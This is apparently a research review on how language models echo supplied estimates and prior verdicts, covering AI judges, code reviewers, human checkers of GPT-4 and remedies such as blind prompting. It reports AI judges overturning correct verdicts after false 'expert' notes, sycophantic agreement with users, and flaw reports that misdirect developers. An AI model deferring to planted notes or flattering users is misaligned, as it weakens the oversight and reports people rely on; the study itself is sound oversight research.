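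For the 219 cases that the classifier had labeled correctly, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label instead. GPT-4.1 switched to that label in 10 percent of the cases it had answered correctly without seeing one. In ordinary use it would have seen the correct label in these cases, but the experiment didn't measure how much that would help. The classifier's label deserved considerable weight, since the classifier was right in 219 of all 441 cases and GPT-4.1, when it saw no label, was right in 215. In the 222 cases that the classifier got wrong, GPT-4.1 made 23 fewer corrections when it saw the classifier's label. Seeing the correct labels would make up for that if it raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 219 cases from 76 to 87 percent.

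### Claimed majorities and authorities

In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) told five models that most people favored an answer that was actually worse. On one set of paired responses, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 73 to 37 percent and GPT-4o's from 76 to 65 percent. On factual questions in four subjects, the five models' average accuracy never fell by more than 4 points. Part of this difference is reasonable, because a reported majority is highly relevant evidence when the task is to pick the response people prefer, but less relevant when the task is to solve a chemistry problem.

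Newer AI judges are better at resisting majority opinion. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) told models that 60 to 90 percent of people preferred the worse response. Some verdicts change even when the same prompt is sent twice, so the researchers subtracted those changes. After that subtraction, none of the five ordinary language models from 2026 clearly changed more than 5 verdicts in 100.

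But five of eight *typed decision models* did. These models return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text, and typically cost about one thirty-seventh as much per judgment. Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, changed 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, while two decision models built on it changed 26 and 27. A cheap judge can therefore be much more prone to echoing than the model it was built on. In most of the tests, the irrelevant information mainly changed verdicts that the models were unsure of. It reversed 30 percent of the verdicts that decision models had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3 percent of those above 0.9.

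Appeals to authority can have the opposite effect. When Wang and colleagues attached authoritative references to wrong answers, the models' average accuracy on one preference set rose by 8 points. They suggest that the references prompted more careful checking. Lukassen and colleagues attached invented citations to the better response as well as the worse one, and their results point to a simpler explanation, which is that the models avoided the citation wherever it appeared. A typical decision model's accuracy rose from 66 to 81 percent when the citation was on the worse response and fell to 41 percent when it was on the better one. The ordinary judges from 2026 also turned against better responses that carried a citation. Since the citations were fake and some were implausible, this distrust may have been justified. But if a test attaches citations only to wrong answers, the distrust will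 look like better judgment.

As in the hint experiments, the models' explanations are a poor guide to these influences. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), labels attributing responses to an expert, another person or a language model shifted the AI judges' verdicts, but the judges never mentioned the labels and instead gave reasons such as clarity and completeness.

### Judges that can inspect the work

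An AI judge with tools can run the tests or open the database, so it needs to rely less on an earlier reviewer. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four such judges on software, file, database and web research tasks with known outcomes. Each judge assessed each task three times, and the majority verdict counted. The judge then repeated the process with a note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion.

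False notes overturned as many as 40 percent of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the model and the type of task. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 18 percent across all five sets of tasks. Even a remark from someone who admitted they had only skimmed the work reversed about one correct verdict in ten. The note may not have caused every reversal, because majority voting reduces random changes between runs but doesn't eliminate them.

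In one case, an AI agent had moved 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and correct, with and without the note. But with the note, it failed the work and wrote that it deferred to the expert. Brown and colleagues call this *over-trust*, and attribute to it 67 percent of Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals and 75 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's. The two open-weight judges more often stopped checking too soon or invented a problem. Three AI models classified the reversals, including Opus 4.7, which also broke ties, so the percentages are less certain than the reversals themselves.

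The Claude judges reversed correct verdicts more often on tasks where they took more steps, so a long investigation doesn't guarantee an independent verdict. The extra steps may not have caused the reversals, since difficult tasks take more steps and also leave more room for doubt.

The note's effect depended heavily on its wording. In a separate test, Sonnet 4.6 looked for particular types of error, and telling it that the errors were present influenced it far more than asking it to check for them. A note that named a reviewer but gave no finding had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length.

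### Code that someone has already marked safe

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 435 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code and 435 harmless counterparts. The prompt stated that an automated analysis had marked the code safe or vulnerable, regardless of whether the code was actually vulnerable. The table shows how much the share of code the models flagged rose, in percentage points, when the prompt said "vulnerable" instead of "safe".

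| Model | Change in vulnerable code flagged | Change in harmless code flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | +41 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28 | +32 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +25 | +20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4 | +5 |
| GPT-5.2 | −9 | −11 |

The earlier verdict changed how suspicious most models were of all code, but it didn't make them better at finding flaws. GPT-5.2 shifted slightly in the opposite direction from the verdict. A softer statement, that the code had passed or failed its checks before merging, reduced the difference in Claude's results on vulnerable code from 28 points to 10.

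The task's wording had a similar effect. All eight models flagged more vulnerable code when asked to find violations of security guidelines than when asked to verify that the code followed them, by an average of 20 points. They also raised more false alarms.

Shahriar and colleagues argue that a model using the earlier verdict sensibly would not raise more false alarms, because a closer look at harmless code would find nothing wrong. That assumes the model can tell harmless code from vulnerable code, but only 49 to 55 percent of the code these models flagged was vulnerable, about what random flagging would achieve. A model with so little evidence of its own should rely on an earlier scan if it has reason to trust it, and would then flag more harmless code as well as more vulnerable code.

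The explanations are stronger evidence of a problem. When the prompt named a senior security engineer as the author, GPT-5.2 flagged nine vulnerable pieces of code that it had otherwise passed, but it fully identified the real flaw in only two. The other seven reports count as detections, but most would send a developer looking for the wrong bug.

### Judges that share the author's mistakes

A judge can repeat a mistake without seeing any earlier verdict, as GPT-4.1 did with the messaging campaigns. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how this affects the grades that judges give. Their measure of similarity, which allows for the models' accuracy, is called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

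CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. If each gives the right answer an average probability of 0.7 on four-option questions, they should both be right 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of the time and pick the same wrong option 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 3 percent of the time. Expected agreement is therefore 52 percent. If they agree 76 percent of the time, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5, compared with zero for unrelated models.

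Nine AI judges graded 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher grades to models more similar to themselves. Accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, which could explain some of this, but similarity and grades still had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71 percent of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct, and 67 percent of answers from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41 percent of the time and the Llama model 51 percent.

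Goel and colleagues compare this to recruiters who favor applicants like themselves, but shared mistakes could produce the same result without any such preference. A judge that would give a wrong answer itself will mark that answer correct when another model gives it. The study can't distinguish the two explanations, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish causation. Either explanation is a reason to choose a checker that makes different mistakes from the model it checks. As with other advisors that share mistakes, hiding the first verdict or adding judges doesn't remove the overlap.

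### People checking an AI's answer

*Scalable oversight* is research into how a weaker but trusted judge, such as a person, can evaluate a more capable AI system. The judge will often know the system's answer before evaluating it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested how well 106 freelancers could check GPT-4's answers to 48 two-option questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and the invented language Lojban:

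1. The participants estimated the probability of each option.
2. They read GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were right most of the time but not always. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions for checking it.
3. They revised their estimates, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

GPT-4 answered 75 percent of the questions correctly. The participants' final answers were correct 74 percent of the time without the suggestions and 73 percent with them, so they would have done as well by accepting every GPT-4 answer. After their research, they were on average more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI.

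Finding no mistake justifies some extra confidence in an answer, but checking should not raise average confidence in wrong answers. Suppose research exposes one wrong answer in five and never casts doubt on a right one. If someone starts out 75 percent confident, their confidence should rise to 79 percent after finding no mistake and fall to zero after finding one. Their average confidence in wrong answers should therefore drop to about 63 percent.

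The participants responded to the evidence to some extent, since their confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right. The result rests on only 12 wrong answers, which may have been on questions where online sources mislead non-experts. Every group saw GPT-4's answer before doing the research, so the experiment can't show how much better participants would have done without it.

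Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and others, in which people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On the factual questions, participants who exchanged more messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This suggests that many answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

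A person who accepts a model's answer whenever they don't know better can score higher than either would alone, without evaluating the model's reasoning. If a person knows the answers to 30 percent of two-option questions and guesses the rest, they score 65 percent. With a model that is right 70 percent of the time on every kind of question, the pair scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79 percent. The pair's advantage over the model disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. A test of human oversight should therefore compare its judges with a person who uses this strategy.

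### The case for showing reviewers what came before

Judges in court are supposed to let arguments change their minds. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) point out that a judge who never yields to a compelling argument is as bad as one who always agrees with the last argument heard. A reviewer who ignores a sound earlier finding makes the same mistake as the judge who never yields.

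In Brown and colleagues' experiment, Sonnet 4.6 corrected 30 percent of its wrong verdicts when shown true notes from earlier reviews, but reversed 18 percent of its right verdicts when shown false ones. In about a third of the helpful corrections across the experiment, the judge made a useful check that it had previously skipped. Suppose Sonnet is right 80 percent of the time without notes, the notes' errors are unrelated to its own, and notes that agree with it change nothing. Showing it the notes then improves its accuracy if they are right more than about 71 percent of the time. If they are right 90 percent of the time, its accuracy rises by 4 points. An instruction to distrust earlier reviews cut harmful reversals to 5 percent but also cut helpful ones to 12 percent, which would reduce that 4-point gain to less than 2 points.

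A blind second reviewer has to repeat work the first has done, and may miss a problem the first could have pointed out. If a submission needs both approvals, a blind check also rejects more sound work. Suppose 900 of 1,000 submissions are sound. With the reviewers from the earlier example, a blind second check lets 4 flawed submissions through instead of 12, but the pair rejects 171 sound ones instead of about 130. Whether catching eight more flawed submissions is worth about 40 more false rejections depends on how much harm a flaw would do.

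If the second reviewer makes the final decision alone, the first reviewer's accuracy matters most. Suppose the first is a specialist who approves 99 percent of sound work and 2 percent of flawed work. Her approval multiplies the odds that the work is sound by about 50. If the second is an ordinary reviewer, his judgment that the work is flawed divides those odds by 8. If half of all submissions are sound, the work still has an 86 percent chance of being sound, and the second reviewer should approve it against his own judgment.

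## What reduces echoing, and at what cost?

The surest way to stop a model from echoing an estimate is to keep the estimate out of its prompt. Other methods let the model see the estimate and try to limit or undo its influence, but the evidence for most of them is weaker.

### Withholding the estimate

A model can't copy a number it hasn't seen. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, had six models look for grammatical errors in 123 short passages. Some prompts gave no count, while others overstated or understated the number of errors by two. Between the low and high stated counts, a difference of four, the number of errors reported by two GPT and two Claude models moved by 3.3 to 3.7, and the number reported by two Gemini models by only about 0.1 to 0.2. On one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one real error when it was given no count.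 When it was told there were six, it reported the same error and five that didn't exist.

Even telling the models the correct number of errors did little to help them find the errors. When the prompt stated the number, GPT-5.4's score for reporting it correctly rose from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for identifying the right errors stayed near 0.20. Yang recommends blind prompts as the default for this kind of test.

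Withholding an estimate also deprives the model of any useful information it contains. In the earnings example, the model errs by 10 cents without the consensus and by 4.5 cents when it gives a good consensus the efficient weight. Without an estimate, GPT-5.4 overcounted errors by 7.3 on average in passages that contained three to seven, so a client who wanted only the count would have done better to supply a decent estimate.

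Withholding the consensus also fails if the model can still get it from another source. Even with the sentence stating the rating removed, GPT-5.1 gave the same rating as the analyst for 87 percent of stock reports. The reports still contained the analyst's arguments, which could have influenced its answers. The model may also have learned the consensus in training.

The blind answer has to come from a conversation that never contained the estimate. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and the small model Qwen2.5 7B yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They showed each model the person's race and gender, then added a version of the case without those details and told the model to consider only that version. With this instruction, the models' answers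 were farther from their truly blind answers than with no instruction.

### Asking first and revealing later

A client can keep the model's own evidence and still use the consensus by asking in stages:

1. Ask the question without the consensus, several times if possible, and record the average.
2. Show the consensus and ask for a revised answer.
3. Report the blind answer, the revised answer and the consensus together.

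A client who wants one number can use the revised answer, while one who is averaging many advisors can use their blind answers and add the consensus once at the end, so that it isn't counted repeatedly. Comparing the two answers also shows how far the model moved toward the consensus. The client can record each case once the company reports its earnings, and eventually work out how far the model should have moved. Estimize used much the same procedure with people in its pilot.

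The main risk is that the model keeps its first answer when it should change it. *DERELAB* (2026) tests whether models change a conclusion when new facts overturn it. On problems about rules with exceptions, GPT-5.1 kept its first answer in 43 percent of the cases where the correct answer had changed, and Qwen3-32B did so in 48 percent. The problem isn't universal, since GPT-5-mini kept its answer in only 2 percent, and GPT-5.1 in only 5 percent on another type of problem. But Gemma 3 also became overconfident when it could see its earlier answer, as described above.

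Asking for the revised answer in a separate conversation prevents the model from clinging to its first answer, but Gemma then gave opposing advice far too much weight. A client with a record of past errors can avoid both problems by calculating the combination of the first answer and the advice instead of asking the model for it.

Christian and Mazor automated the blind step with a tool that lets a model send a question to a fresh copy of itself. They asked models which side was right in a personal dispute and gave them the answer of a copy that didn't know which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 agreed with the copy 79 percent of the time and Qwen 85 percent. GPT-4.1 agreed more often when the copy favored the user (83 percent) than when it didn't (76 percent), so some bias toward the user remained. The models rarely used the tool in these disputes when the choice was left to them. A developer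 should therefore build the blind call into the system, which uses more computing and slows the reply.

### Filtering opinions out of the text

Removing the rating isn't enough if an analyst's views run through the whole report. Hu and Zhao deleted every sentence containing a word marked as strongly subjective in the MPQA Subjectivity Lexicon, a standard word list. They then compared the models' ratings with later stock returns.

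Compared with removing only the rating, accuracy rose from 33.6 to 34.2 percent for GPT-5.1, from 33.9 to 35.9 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 33.8 to 35.7 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet. Hu and Zhao report a gain of about 2 to 4 points for most open models. Their detailed results imply gains of 5 to 7 points for several that had scored below 28 percent, which is worse than guessing, so much of that improvement only brought them up to chance.

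These gains don't mean much on this task. Neutral was the most common outcome, so a model that ignored the report would gain a tenth of a point of accuracy for every additional 1 percent of companies it rated neutral. If deleting enthusiastic sentences raised a model's share of neutral ratings from 30 to 50 percent, its accuracy would rise by 2 points without any better judgment. After filtering, every model still scored below the 40 percent it would have got by always answering "neutral".

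The filter can also delete evidence. If a sentence reported a fall in profit margins and called it disastrous, the filter would remove the figure along with the adjective. And if an analyst argued for a company using only favorable facts, the filter would leave that argument unchanged.

### Retraining on "independent" answers

Hu and Zhao also retrained three small open models with *direct preference optimization*. This method uses pairs of answers to the same prompt to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The prompt was the original report, including its opinions. The rejected, "herded" answer followed the analyst's reasoning.

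Hu and Zhao produced the preferred, "independent" answers by giving a model the report without the analyst's opinions, telling it the rating that the later stock return justified, and asking for reasoning that led to that rating. After this training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 38.2 percent, compared with 33.1 percent for the original model on the original reports. Llama 3 8B went from 33.4 to 37.1 percent, and Qwen2 7B from 33.1 to 35.2 percent.

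The preferred answers are flawed because their author knew the outcome. Stock returns over the next 60 trading days depend heavily on news that no report could contain. The training therefore rewards a model for confidently justifying whatever happened, even when the evidence at the time didn't favor it.

The training also rewards disagreement. The analysts' ratings matched the outcomes only a third of the time, so if the training reports were typical, about two thirds of the preferred answers contradicted the analyst. Analysts rated 0.3 percent of companies bearish, but 30 percent of the outcomes were bearish. A model could learn to give fewer bullish ratings and more neutral ones, which would raise its accuracy even if it read the reports no better. Hu and Zhao conclude that the training reduces herding, but the accuracy figures don't show how often the retrained models would adopt a false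 rating.

Using the model's own blind answers as the preferred ones would remove the hindsight, but it would also teach the model to ignore every consensus, including good ones.

### Changing the instructions

#### Telling the model to ignore the number

Plain instructions to ignore a number mostly fail. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* tested such an instruction on 12 questions with forecasts attributed to players of a prediction game, whom the prompt called experts. The published differences between answers after high and low forecasts imply that the forecasts had an average pull of 0.78 on GPT-4o without the instruction and 0.88 with it. For GPT-4, the pull was 0.88 without it and 0.89 with it.

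In the same study, showing GPT-4 both forecasts at once had some success. When one was above its blind answer and the other below, its new answer was close to the blind one. This doesn't show that GPT-4 was judging for itself, though. On a question about the temperature in Ottawa, the forecasts were 60°F and 76°F and the blind answer was 68°F, so averaging the forecasts would also have given 68°F.

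Christian and Mazor tested how instructions affected GPT-4.1's answers when it knew a person's race and gender. They measured how far these answers remained from its blind answers, which it gave without that information. The distances are in log-odds, where 2.3 means a tenfold change in the odds of answering "yes".

| Instruction to GPT-4.1 | Average distance from blind answer |
|---|---|
| None | 3.9 |
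| Ignore race and gender | 4.6 |
| Don't discriminate | 4.9 |
| Consider only the version without those details | 7.3 |
| Answer as if you didn't know | 9.2 |

The instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups, but they made individual decisions less like the blind ones. GPT-4.1 apparently couldn't predict what it would have decided without the information.

Results for other models and tasks are slightly better. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that a warning to disregard earlier scores didn't reduce the scores' total effect on an AI judge's grades, but it somewhat improved accuracy on real messaging campaigns. Jhang told models how a situation had turned out and asked how likely that outcome had seemed beforehand. Telling them to set the outcome aside lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates by about 4 percentage points and Gemini 3.8 Flash's, at its high reasoning setting,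 by less than 1.

A more specific instruction may help. When Kraishan asked models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, anchoring fell in all five scenarios tested, though with so few scenarios the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). In the bargaining experiment described earlier, a warning about the seller's tactic also helped some reasoning models.

#### Asking for several estimates

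People can sometimes improve on their first guess by averaging it with a second. In November 2026, Jhang reported a large test of a similar idea for language models. Each model gave five estimates in one reply, with a weight for each, and the experimenter averaged them.

The effect on anchoring differed between models. On a scale where 1 means the answers follow a random number completely, Qwen3-8B's anchoring fell from 0.95 to 0.34, but gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.04 to 0.20. Jhang preregistered 45 tests across several biases, and some did not concern the new format. Eleven confirmed an effect, but only one was clearly large enough to matter by the study's own standard, and it was harmful. When gpt-oss-120b had just been told that an event had happened, asking for five estimates lowered the probability it gave that event by about 11 points.

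A follow-up tested four models on problems with exact answers. Some required updating a probability on new evidence, and others gave the same facts as either success rates or failure rates.

| Request | Average error, updating problems | Average error, success-or-failure problems |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5.1 points | 7.9 points |
| Work through the arithmetic first | 0.8 points | 0.0 points |
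| Five estimates | 7.8 points | 0.1 points |
| Five estimates with weights | 10.5 points | 2.1 points |

Asking for five estimates nearly eliminated errors on one kind of problem but increased them on the other. Asking for weights increased errors on both. The weighted averaging itself didn't cause this, because a plain average of the same replies gave almost the same errors.

Five estimates in one reply are also far from independent, since the model has already seen the supplied number and its own earlier estimates when it writes each one. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol gave estimates of 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 percent. Their weighted average was 1.9 percent, close to the 2 percent it gave as a single answer in a separate conversation. The format can also weaken the influence of good advice. For gpt-oss-120b and both Gemini setups, it reduced the effect of an independent adviser who had reviewed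 the person's circumstances.

### Describing the source

A model can weigh an estimate sensibly only if it has some information about where the estimate came from. "Consensus: $2.00" provides none. A better description would be "Average of 14 analysts' forecasts from March 3, made before the April sales figures. Over the past 40 quarters, this average has typically missed by 5 cents." The model can then allow for the consensus's accuracy and for news that the analysts hadn't seen. Stating whether the analysts worked separately and which documents they used would also help.

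Kapetanovic and colleagues didn't tell the AI judges in their experiment who had assigned the earlier score, why, or how much the text had changed since then.

Newer models can make good use of a track record, as their bets on humans and algorithms showed. But describing a source doesn't guarantee that a model will give it the right weight. GPT-5.1 moved nearly four times too far from the market price even when instructed to lean toward it. *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) found that, for models scoring images, the wording around an irrelevant number changed its influence but seldom removed it. The exception was Gemma-4-E4B, which showed no clear response to a number presented without context.

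A good description requires a record that many clients don't have. A confident but inaccurate description could do more harm than a bare number, since Claude Opus 4.5 gave impossible statistics almost as much weight as valid ones.

### Correcting the answer afterward

If the client knows the model's own weight k, they can recover the blind estimate from the exposed one. Rearranging f = ky + (1 − k)c gives

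y = (f − (1 − k)c) / k.

This correction needs no second call, so the client can apply it to old answers or to a system that they can't run again.

The formula is the same as y = c + (f − c)/k, so it divides any error in the exposed estimate by k. The table shows the results when the true blind estimate is $2.40.

| True own weight | Exposed estimate | Error in y from a 1-cent error in f | Recovered y if the client's k is too low by 0.03 |
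|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $2.20 | 2 cents | $2.43 |
| 0.25 | $2.10 | 4 cents | $2.45 |
| 0.10 | $2.04 | 10 cents | $2.57 |
| 0.05 | $2.02 | 20 cents | $3.00 |
| 0 | $2.00 | Can't be recovered | Can't be recovered |

As the weight an advisor gives its own estimate approaches zero, rounding to the nearest cent is enough to make the recovered blind estimate useless. At zero, every blind estimate leads to the same exposed estimate, so no formula can recover the blind one.

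Some models are already at that point. In Yang's experiment, the GPT and Claude models' average weights on their own judgment were between 0.06 and 0.18, and even these figures overstate their independence. When the supplied count was too high, those models repeated it exactly in 93 to 100 percent of cases, so most of their answers contained no judgment of their own to recover.

The formula also assumes that the answer moves in proportion to the supplied number, but GPT-4.1, when used as a judge, sometimes lowered its grades by the same amount whatever the earlier score was.

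Sometimes a model has no blind estimate to recover. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gpt-oss-120B ignored supplied numbers on general-knowledge questions it could already answer, but followed them almost completely on questions about invented quantities, with an index of 0.90 to 1.01. Copying the supplied number was arguably reasonable on those questions, because it was the only information the model had.

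### Overcorrection

A model that has learned to disagree by default is as uninformative as one that has learned to agree by default. Suppose it rejects 90 percent of an analyst's correct ratings and 90 percent of the wrong ones. A rejection then gives the client no reason to doubt the rating, because it is equally likely whether the analyst is right or wrong.

Telling a model not to be sycophantic can make it overcorrect. In the disputes Christian and Mazor tested, GPT-4.1 normally favored the user's side by an average of 9.3 in log-odds. With that instruction, it favored the other side by 5.9, and the merits of the dispute still mattered less than they should have.

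Newer models may overcorrect too, though by much less. When Jhang told models to set a known outcome aside, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and both Gemini setups gave that outcome a slightly lower probability than they had given it without knowing what happened. Jhang cautions that the wording of the question or random variation in the first estimates could also explain the difference.

Developers can catch overcorrection by testing a model with both good and bad suggestions. A remedy is useful if the model rejects more of the bad ones while still accepting most of the good ones. More reasoning made GPT-5 reject both good and bad diagnoses, and the instruction to distrust earlier reviews had a similar effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A test with only bad suggestions would make both changes look like pure improvements.

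### Matching the remedy to the purpose

| Purpose | Suitable remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One accurate number, with past outcomes available | Get a blind answer and combine it with the consensus by formula | Needs a record of both sources' errors |
| One accurate number, without past outcomes | Ask first, then reveal a well-described consensus | The model may choose the wrong weight |
| An average of many advisors | Collect blind answers and add the consensus once | Each answer is less accurate alone |
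| A check for missed mistakes | Record a blind verdict before showing earlier findings | Repeats some work |
| Use of old answers | Apply the recovery formula if the own weight is well above zero | Magnifies errors |

Filtering is worth adding when the material mixes facts with someone's conclusions, provided the client checks what the filter removes. Retraining makes sense only for a developer who can test the retrained model on sources of varying quality.

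For some clients, none of these remedies is worthwhile. If the blind answer would add little or nothing to the consensus, as in the earlier earnings examples, a client who needs only one number may as well use the consensus without asking the model.
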